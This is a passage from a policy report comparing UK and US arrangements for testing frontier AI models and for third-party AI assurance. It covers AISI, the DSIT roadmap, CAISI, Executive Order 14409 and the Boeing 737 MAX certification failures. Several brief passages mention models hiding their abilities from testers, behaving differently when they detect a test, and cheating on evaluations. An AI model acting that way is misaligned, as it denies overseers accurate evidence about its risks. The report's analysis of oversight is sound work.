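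A law can compel a company to hand over a model more easily than it can make the company's engineers candid. Staff who fear a bad verdict may answer only the question asked, or deliver the model only a few days before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that compulsory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient if a model can hide its abilities from testers.

Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a company cannot secure a pass by withholding information. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access. The idea is sensible, but it works only if an unfavourable finding has consequences. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought posed a serious risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In his answer, on Parallel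 Parliament, Narayan referred to procurement law and legislation on chemical and biological hazards, but named no power to stop the release itself.

Moving assurance elsewhere would not solve the problem of assessors depending on developers to invite them either. A private assessor that a developer both invites and pays has more to lose from a harsh conclusion than AISI does. Keeping AISI out of assurance may protect the flow of information to the government, but it would not make the verdict more reliable.

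### Writing the rules and advising on repairs

An assessor can compromise its judgement by writing the criteria it applies, or by advising on the work it later checks. Kalkar and colleagues want to rule out both. In their scheme, lawmakers and standards bodies set the requirements but do no evaluations. Evaluators may not sell advice to the companies they evaluate, and the body that licenses evaluators does no evaluations itself. The ban on advice is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which similarly restricts American financial auditors.

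Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also treated it as obvious that an organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them. Critics have similarly faulted the US National Security Agency for both setting a standard and applying it.

AISI would break the rule on advice if it began to certify models. In 2024 it described itself as a "constructive partner" to developers, and in April 2026 Narayan said its work included suggesting mitigations. OpenAI says its voluntary work with the British and American institutes, including joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse, has led to real improvements in security. This help probably does more for the public than a certificate would. But testers who check a fix they suggested may look hardest for the weaknesses they had already thought of.

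One argument for combining the two functions is that experts are scarce. Another is that regulators in other dangerous industries already combine them. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine systems of inspection and audit, mostly American. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. The US Food and Drug Administration also both sets rules and applies them. It issues guidance on how companies should validate their testing methods and decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell, though it leaves the clinical trials to the companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite the agency's funding, which comes partly from fees on drug companies, as a model for AI, although the agency does not fit their own rule that those who set rules should not apply them.

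Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the work themselves where accidents could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking is expensive. Frontier AI has most of these features, though experts disagree about how much harm it could do. Stein and colleagues recommend direct public involvement in the most critical tests, which require deep access to a model. However, they recorded who did the work and did not measure how well it went, so their study does not establish that industries should combine the roles, as several do.

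### What the Boeing 737 MAX does and does not support

Aviation offers some evidence about how well combined roles work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for airliners and decides whether each new design complies, but delegates some of the checking to manufacturers' employees. In March 2017 it certified the first aircraft in Boeing's 737 MAX family, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two of these aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reported that the committee's Democratic staff blamed both the company and the agency.

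Much of the inquiry concerned MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The investigators found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which helped the company avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to a passage quoted by Good Morning America. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* noted that Boeing employees performed some of the FAA's duties on its behalf and that the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, denied that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

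Boeing employees helped vouch for Boeing's design, so the plainest lesson is that a certifier must be independent of the manufacturer. That supports using a third party, but it does not settle whether the third party may also write the rules. HeraldNet reports a more relevant complaint from the investigators, that an aircraft could comply with FAA regulations and still be "fundamentally flawed and unsafe". An agency is probably slow to notice this about regulations it wrote, because it would have to admit that they fell short.

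But the investigators also wanted the FAA to take more direct responsibility for checking new designs, which would give more of the work to the body that writes the rules. They evidently thought relying on the manufacturer was more dangerous than combining public roles in one body. AI experts are scarce, so if a government divided AISI's specialists between a testing body and a certifying body, each would have fewer of them and might rely more on the developers' own staff, which is close to what went wrong with the MAX.

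The way Boeing classified its software also has a counterpart in AI. Testers rely partly on the developer to tell them what is new in a model and which safeguards it will have. If the developer describes a dangerous new ability as minor, the testers may check it only lightly. Making the testers certifiers as well would give that description greater consequences without making it more accurate.

The FAA's treatment of its own experts suggests a more modest reform, in which managers who want a product approved cannot rewrite the findings of the people who examined it. A government can do this within one organisation, for instance by having the technical team sign and keep its own report.

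### A few models and many thousands of uses

Central testing is feasible because few companies build frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months. At that pace, five developers would release about 30 models a year, nearly twice as many as the AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated in its first year. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so it could probably give each model at least a basic test.

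A national AI safety body that evaluates models itself could not do the same for all the products built on them. If 10,000 products needed checking and each check took two people a week, the work would occupy about 400 people for a year, and much of it would need repeating as the products changed. Governments already face this problem with radio equipment. Stein and colleagues found that there are too many radio devices for American authorities to check one by one, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the authorities only supervise the auditors.

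Testing the model cannot replace these checks either. Kalkar and colleagues describe a model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may need an outside evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* that tests of a model such as GPT-4 reveal very little about the overall safety of an app built on it, because safety also depends on the people and the setting. British policy follows the same reasoning. In an exchange published by Westminster Brief, Narayan named three separate parts of the government's approach: AISI, a wider assurance industry, and regulation of AI where people use it.

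Brundage and colleagues accept the need for checks at both levels but object to treating them as independent. They argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. For example, an assessor hired by a hospital to check a chatbot for patients can compare its answers with doctors' advice, but cannot tell whether the developer will change the model next month or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. To find out, the assessor would need access to the developer's records and the model's inner workings.

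AISI's tests measure a few dangerous abilities but do not amount to an audit, so the hospital's assessor would still have to take most of the developer's promises on trust.

Yet one check can depend on another even when different organisations carry them out. Brundage and colleagues themselves want several layers, with audits of frontier developers at the bottom and checks suited to particular industries and settings above them. For that to work, information has to pass between the layers. Kalkar and colleagues point out that companies building on a model rarely have the developer's information, and they want evaluators to share relevant findings with those companies. They would also require a new review whenever the developer releases an updated version.

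An assessor can measure how accurately a program reads X-rays from local patients without knowing how the developer trained the model. But without help from people who know the underlying model, the assessor cannot promise that the program will stay that accurate.

The number of products is a strong reason to involve other organisations, but it only supports having different organisations handle models and products. It does not support separating measuring from vouching, since the hospital's assessor would do both for the chatbot. Nor does it settle who, if anyone, should vouch for the frontier model.

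### Separate organisations, teams or statements

The four reasons support different degrees of separation, and some would no longer hold if the law or the science changed. The rules on criteria and advice need separate rows because they require different remedies.

| Reason | What it supports | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|
| The science is too young | Separate statements: publish the measurement and say what it leaves open | Only partly; deciding what risk to accept will never be a measurement |
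| Testers need invitations | Separate organisations, while access is voluntary | No; a legal right of access would remove most of it |
| Rule-writers should not judge compliance | Separate teams, with published criteria that outsiders can challenge | Yes |
| Advisers should not check their own advice | Separate organisations for firms that sell advice; separate teams in a public institute | Yes, though a larger pool of experts would justify stricter rules |
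| Uses far outnumber models | Separate organisations for checking products | Yes |

A consultancy that sells advice to a developer has fees to protect when it later audits the same company, even if a different department does the audit. AISI is a public institute and charges developers nothing, so it has no such fees to protect. Its staff may be attached to their own ideas, but a second team that had no part in the repair could test it well enough, provided the institute published who did what.

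The case for keeping AISI out of assurance altogether rests mostly on its lack of a legal right to test models. If parliament granted that right, an AISI team that had not advised the developer could reasonably give limited assurance on narrow claims, such as that a model stayed below an agreed danger threshold under stated conditions. The team still could not certify the model as safe, and somebody accountable to the public would have to set the threshold.

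## The United Kingdom: one body tests, others build the assurance market

The United Kingdom is the clearest example of dividing testing from assurance. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, while other organisations try to build an industry that can vouch for the AI that businesses and public services use. According to the UK government's September 2025 roadmap for that industry, AISI works on the security risks of advanced AI, whereas assurance covers "the entire AI value chain", from the company that develops a model to the one that uses it.

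### Who does what, and with what power

AISI works mainly for ministers and cannot compel a developer to do anything. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also set assurance policy. DSIT could fund research and bring people together, but nothing in its roadmap requires a company to buy assurance.

Four older organisations supply most of the assurance market's infrastructure. UKAS accredits certifiers and laboratories, and BSI publishes British standards. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, develops reliable ways to measure things. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is a professional body for people who work in computing.

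| Body | Work on AI | Mainly for | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tests frontier models and researches safeguards | Ministers | None over developers |
| DSIT (until July 2026) | Set and funded assurance policy | Assurance firms and their customers | Money and persuasion |
| UKAS | Checks the organisations that certify others | Anyone relying on a certificate | Can refuse or withdraw accreditation |
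| BSI | Publishes standards; sells certification and testing | Companies | Can refuse a certificate |
| NPL | Develops methods for measuring AI | Industry and government | None |
| BCS | Leads work on an assurance profession | Practitioners and employers | Over its own members |
| Sector regulators | Apply existing law where organisations use AI | The public | Can enforce the law |

Only the regulators can enforce the law against companies that use AI. The medicines regulator, for example, oversees software that counts as a medical device, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how banks treat their customers. This fits the government's policy of regulating most AI at the point of use. But a 2024 report, summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, found that existing regulators often lacked the money, expertise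 and powers to deal with risks specific to AI. Ministers have since promised to strengthen the regulators.

BSI publishes standards and also sells checks against them, two roles that Kalkar and colleagues would keep apart. UKAS provides some protection by assessing BSI's certification business as it would any other. However, UKAS judges whether a certifier applies a standard competently, which does not show that the standard is strict enough.

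### How big the market is

According to the roadmap, 524 companies operated in the British AI assurance market in 2024. They employed an estimated 12,500 people, or about 24 per company, and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in). Officials put the British market as larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those in the United States, Germany and France.

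The same document cites 161 "UK-based assurance firms", from a survey DSIT published in November 2024. DSIT does not explain why the two figures differ. Its wording suggests that 524 covers every company active in the market, probably including foreign firms and firms that do assurance as a sideline, while 161 covers a narrower group based in Britain. Neither figure is a count of independent assessors. The minister's foreword says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so a buyer seeking an outside opinion has far fewer than 524 companies to choose from.

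The forecasts are even less reliable, and are best read as statements of what ministers hope for. In its 2024 survey, DSIT estimated that the market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035 if action was taken. Ten months later, the roadmap raised the figure to £18.8 billion if barriers to adopting AI came down. A June 2026 press release included both the £18.8 billion figure and a trade body's prediction of sixfold growth, which matches the older forecast.

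### Four barriers

The roadmap names four things that hold the market back: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

Quality comes first because buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. In 2025, none of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm.

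Assurance firms also struggle to find staff who understand machine learning, law and technical standards. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, studied what AI auditors need to know and found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because the relevant courses are expensive and of little practical use. Auditors also have to judge an AI system's wider effects on society, which a purely technical course would leave out.

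Even a skilled assessor needs information from the client. Some assessments require only documents, while others require the training data or access to the model's inner workings. Clients worry about giving away commercial secrets, and those who don't know what an assessor needs may hand over too much and create a security risk.

On innovation, DSIT found few places where developers and assessors could do research together, and little commercial incentive to fund that research. Assessors who rarely see how companies build new models will find it hard to invent tests for those models.

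### Why DSIT started with people

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. Suppose a bank hires a firm to check its loan-scoring system for bias. Under professional certification, the auditor would hold a recognised qualification. Under process certification, the firm's method for auditing bias would carry a quality mark. Under accreditation, UKAS would have confirmed that the firm as a whole was competent and impartial.

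Process certification could make audits more consistent and, because it uses international standards, help British firms sell abroad. But it can be slow and expensive. DSIT points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off. AI assurance firms also combine several methods to suit each client, so one certificate might cover only part of a job. A certified method is also hard to change. If experts still disagree about how to measure bias, a quality mark could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to improve.

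DSIT thought it would be difficult to write general accreditation requirements because assurance firms vary so much. A firm that tests chatbots by attacking them, for example, has little in common with one that reviews company policies. DSIT also found too few standards to support accreditation on a large scale.

DSIT judged that professional certification had the most potential in the near term. The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards in computer security, provided a model. But DSIT thought it might be too early to create a regulated profession, so it proposed starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required. Certification could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

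The choice is a sensible first step. An examiner can test whether someone understands statistics and data protection law before anyone agrees on how many mistakes a medical chatbot may make. But a well-qualified auditor will still need a criterion for judging the chatbot, which professional certification does not supply.

DSIT left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap, saying only that its plans would complement a product scheme "should a regime emerge". The most likely explanation is that the missing standards are an even bigger obstacle for products than for methods. A national certificate for AI products would also fit poorly with a policy of leaving each use to its own regulator. A hospital may one day be able to look up an auditor's qualifications, but the government has no plan for a general certification mark for the product itself.

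### What the government has delivered

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names Emma McGuigan as chair and Sharron Gunn, the chief executive of BCS, as vice chair. UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute are founding members, along with two independent experts. AISI is not a founding member. The trade body techUK leads a separate group that represents industry.

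The consortium has an initial term of one year to write the code of ethics, set out the skills and map the information that assessors need, none of which will be binding. BCS has an interest in the outcome, since it had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and would be an obvious candidate to run one. BCS said in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that the government's plans reflected its members' long-standing recommendations.

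Most of the money went to one recipient. The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a statement to parliament, said the fund would focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. On 7 January 2026, before any round had opened, DSIT awarded NPL a four-year contract to run a new Centre for AI Measurement. The award notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before tax. DSIT held no competition, stating in a notice published the same morning that there were no reasonable alternatives for technical reasons.

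NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. If the whole contract comes out of the £11 million, only £500,000 is left for everyone else. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry last updated in late July, still describes the fund as £11 million for research, pilots and prototypes, and lists no awards. DSIT does not appear to have announced any awards besides the centre's contract. Small firms that hoped to bid may instead have to approach the centre, which has advertised "future funding and support opportunities".

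The centre is meant to produce new testing tools, research good practice and help companies check their assurance products. It planned its official launch for 10 November 2026. Its contract emphasises highly capable AI systems, which brings it close to AISI's subject. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says that NPL and AISI together "anchor" the work on innovation and measurement, but the formal link between them looks looser. NPL is the only supplier named in the contract, and in the programme for NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, AISI's part was one deputy director on a discussion panel.

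British ministers talk about testing and assurance as two parts of one policy, but they spend far more on testing. The centre's contract is worth about £2.6 million a year, roughly a twenty-fifth of AISI's annual budget. In the autumn 2026 Budget, AISI received another £120 million, more than ten times the whole innovation fund. techUK's *Budget Bytes* lists no new money for the assurance market among the highlights.

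Accreditation, one of the routes DSIT put off, was already well under way for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven organisations were close to gaining accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, including BSI's certification business and Schellman, which certified Anthropic. Another 12 had applied. This accreditation will help buyers judge whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is reliable, but it does not cover firms that audit a system for bias or test a chatbot.

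### From one department to two

When AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, assurance policy appears to have gone instead to the enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The UK government's announcement did not mention assurance, but the programme for the measurement centre's launch listed Catherine Page as the government's keynote speaker. She leads the department's work on AI adoption across the economy and the growth of the AI sector.

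The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought DSIT "was a department that made sense". For assurance, the main loss is probably informal contact. AISI has learned a good deal about how tests go wrong, including how models cheat, and private assessors could use those lessons. Staff can pass them on less easily between two departments, whose ministers may also have different priorities. Government has also lost some experience, as Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who held senior roles leading DSIT's work on assurance, now runs the AI assurance team at the consultancy Frontier Economics.

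The split has some merit, however. A department that wants to sell British assurance around the world has a reason to prefer reassuring test results, and it no longer controls the testers. The two sides are also still in contact, as the speakers' list for the event at the measurement centre shows. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was due to address that event by video.

### Still no law behind AISI

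AISI has no statutory basis, though ministers once meant to give it one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports in 2024 that DSIT planned to make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day. The report supported independence for AISI but opposed making it a regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted that the promised bill had still not appeared by September 2026. The move to the Cabinet Office has brought AISI closer to the prime minister instead of putting it at arm's length.

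The lack of legal power matters because AISI has recently lost access to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. On 12 October 2026, Narayan said that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding American companies to comply. AISI would therefore still depend partly on US cooperation.

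Narayan promised in the same speech to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, saying they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a bill in the next parliamentary session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under its proposal, ministers would decide what risks the public should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, and could delay or prohibit a release.

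This would fill the largest gap in the British system. AISI tests frontier models but does not vouch for them, and the private market concentrates on ordinary products, so nobody in Britain has the job of checking a frontier developer's claim that its model is safe. The committee would create that job and leave AISI's role mostly unchanged. It also thinks British expertise in testing could support an export industry in assurance. When Burnham spoke about AI at the end of November, 10 Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new international standards for the G20 group of large economies to discuss, but announced no legal powers for AISI.

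### What a hospital or bank can learn from AISI

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot, built on a frontier model, to answer patients' questions about their medicines. AISI's public findings would help somewhat. Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added that protection still varied between companies. The hospital should assume that a determined user can get past the underlying model's safeguards. It can ask the supplier which model the chatbot uses and what further protection the supplier has added.

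A bank may find the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) more useful for defending itself than for choosing software. AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A bank's security team can treat the current gap as a rough deadline. When AISI reports that a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, criminals may have a downloadable model with similar skills, which nobody can switch off, within about half a year.

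Neither organisation will learn much about the service it is buying. Raconteur, a business publication, correctly warns buyers that AISI does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation or industry, and gives no guidance on deploying it safely. AISI also does not endorse vendors and cannot keep a model off the market, although the article says it can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp and may keep the worst models away from buyers.

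| Buyer's question | What AISI offers | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Can people get round the safeguards? | General findings about the models it tests | A security test of the finished service |
| Will it give patients the right dose? | Nothing | A trial on the hospital's own cases |
| Will it treat loan applicants fairly? | Nothing; bias is outside its focus | A bias audit |
| Does the supplier manage AI properly? | Nothing | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier |
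| Is this use lawful? | Nothing | Legal advice and the regulator's guidance |
| Is the assessor any good? | Nothing | Past work and references, until a professional register exists |

Buyers concerned about bias can start with publicly available tools from the winners of a DSIT competition. DSIT spent more than £500,000 on the competition for new ways to audit AI systems for bias, and the four winning teams worked on problems in healthcare, finance, recruitment and higher education. The competition ended in March 2025, a month after AISI dropped bias from its focus.

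Buyers also need to settle who pays if something goes wrong. Raconteur says buyers are liable for any failure once a system is in use. The Commons committee was not sure that the law is adequate, and asked ministers to clarify responsibility along the chain of companies that supply an AI service. Until ministers do, a hospital would be wise to set out liability in the contract.

The contract is also the best place to secure information for an assessor. The hospital can require the supplier to hand over test results, explain how it monitors the chatbot and give notice before changing the underlying model. It will have more trouble getting the same information from the frontier developer, with which it may have no contract. If the supplier cannot get that information either, the hospital can still test the chatbot on its own cases before signing and again whenever the model changes.

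## The United States: federal testing without a power to approve

Like Britain's AISI, CAISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release. It has far less money than AISI and shares the work with intelligence agencies. An executive order of June 2026 gave a central role in judging models' hacking ability to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. When the administration blocked or delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026, CAISI played only a marginal part in the decisions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

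### CAISI's six tasks

NIST, the measurement agency that houses CAISI, gives the center six tasks, which mix evaluation, standards work, and trade and security policy.

| Task | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Standards |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security | Evaluation |
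| Assess American and adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Evaluation, for trade and security policy |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Evaluation, for security policy |
| Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on test methods and tests | Evaluation and coordination |
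| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and work for American dominance of international standards | Trade policy, partly through standards |

Four of the six tasks involve testing, but two of those are mainly meant to inform the government about how foreign models compare with American ones and whether the foreign models are safe to use. Finding out how many companies have adopted a Chinese model is closer to market research than to evaluation.

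None of the tasks involves certifying a model, approving its release or telling a buyer that it is safe. The word "unclassified" also limits the job, leaving other agencies to lead tests that depend on classified information.

### What a measurement agency contributes to assurance

NIST's AI guidance is voluntary for companies. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organisations told Congress that technical standards, test methods and objective evaluation techniques were "prerequisites" for governing AI effectively.

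NIST helps assessors more with measuring than with choosing a criterion. Its widely used AI Risk Management Framework describes how to find, measure and manage an AI system's risks, and an assessor can compare a hospital's practices with that description. But the framework sets no limit on how many fractures a program may miss, so the hospital or a regulator still has to choose one.

CAISI's guidance is also mostly about method. In AI 800-3, a document listed by NIST, it argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. The choice of statistical model affects what a score means. A score on 60 tasks can describe only those tasks or estimate performance on all tasks of the same kind, and the margin of error is wider in the second case.

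CAISI's tests may directly influence at least one kind of federal purchase. The center has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate models during procurement for USAi, a government AI platform. A federal buyer could reject a model that does badly, which CAISI has no power to do itself.

Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the energy, state or war department. Transformer reports that they worry about a conflict between testing for danger and the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth. The worry is reasonable, but companies accept NIST's voluntary standards partly because they regard the agency as impartial, and they might not trust the military as much.

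### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that these earlier partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Tom's Hardware counted all five major American developers as participants, a group that does not include Meta (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

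The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release and do joint research with the developers. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or missing safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so a weapons expert can compare a model's answer with knowledge that no private evaluator is allowed to have.

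By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST did not say how many models these covered or how thorough they were, so the figure can't be compared with the 16 models that AISI evaluated in its first year.

These arrangements give the public little information directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for publishing anything about the tests. Later in May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer. NIST had already emailed the announcement to its subscribers.

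### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about defending computer networks, but its third section deals with frontier models.

That section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners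 get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, not at the public release, and the order does not set how long the public must wait after that. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer three days and still meet the order's terms.

The order expressly rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a high score carries no penalty. It identifies a model that the government wants to see early and wants defenders to have. Another part of the order directs CISA to make such models available, where appropriate, to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

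The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that scores below the threshold might still help someone make a chemical weapon. CAISI remains responsible for looking for that danger under its own mandate. The order does not mention CAISI, and it includes NIST's director only among the officials whom the three lead agencies must consult.

### A framework that few people have read

A White House official said the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework covers models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The White House announced on 3 August that it was complete, but did not release the document, the measures it uses or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The same day, five Democratic senators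 asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*).

Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details of the White House framework before a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

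A small developer that was not at the briefing cannot know what it would be volunteering for. If a company advertises that it follows the federal framework, buyers and other outsiders cannot tell whether that required extensive testing or only filling in forms.

### Who decides that a model is covered

The order gives the NSA director a decision in a sentence that begins "Such a determination shall be made", and readers disagree about which decision it means. The sentence follows an instruction to determine the threshold, so the most literal reading is that the director sets the threshold. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, took it to mean that the director sets the standard and also decides which models meet it. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote in a letter, published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing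 Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), that the agencies set the threshold and the director decides when to share assessments with developers.

The Federation is probably right about how the system will work in practice. The order leaves the judgement of individual models to "the Federal Government" without naming anyone else, and the NSA has the expertise. The Federation objects that nobody outside would have the technical knowledge to catch a mistake. If the director set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could reach the public without early government access, and outsiders could not tell that a lower threshold would have caught it.

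Its remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centers, private or university-run organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor. It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centers would assess frontier models, and officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The government uses a similar procedure, called FedRAMP, to authorise cloud computing services.

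These centers take no money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work, but developers' influence was not the Federation's main complaint. Under the Federation's proposal, the Defense Department would appoint the assessors, who might hesitate to tell the NSA, a powerful part of that department, that the threshold is wrong. A second opinion from inside the defence establishment is still better than none, particularly if the assessor can put its disagreement on record.

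The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, and this request seems easier to justify. A bank that gets a powerful new model weeks before its competitors gains an advantage, and nobody can currently check why it was chosen. Publishing the criteria would not help attackers.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Publishing the tests themselves would carry risks. A developer could train a model on the published tasks, which would make its score meaningless, and a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA would help criminals. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish more, also praised the NSA's expertise and warned that foreign states might steal models or corrupt their training data.

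The speed of reviews also matters because leading developers release models about every two months on average, and a full 30-day review takes up half that time. The Federation concedes that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because its four candidates already have secure facilities, technical staff and Defense Department contracts.

The Congressional Research Service worries instead that the review may be too short to identify the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for hackers. The order came with no new money, so it is unclear what resources the agencies can put into the benchmark.

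The government can easily justify keeping the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but it has a much weaker case for hiding how a developer joins the scheme, how long reviews usually take or how many models have crossed the threshold. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objected more broadly that treating model safety as a national security matter has overshadowed AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

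### Companies promise to arrange their own audits

For assurance, the administration has relied on a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk.

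Under the accord, companies should keep internal teams that monitor their models, commission independent external assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any shortcomings. This is closer to assurance than anything in CAISI's mandate, because the committee that receives each report has a duty to act on it.

The reports go to people inside the company, though, and the published terms do not require the company to show them to anyone else. The terms also do not specify who counts as independent or what criteria an assessor should apply. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies keep the promise. As a federal tester, CAISI could check some of the auditors' findings against its own, but the accord does not give it that task.

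### Money, staff and a vacant post

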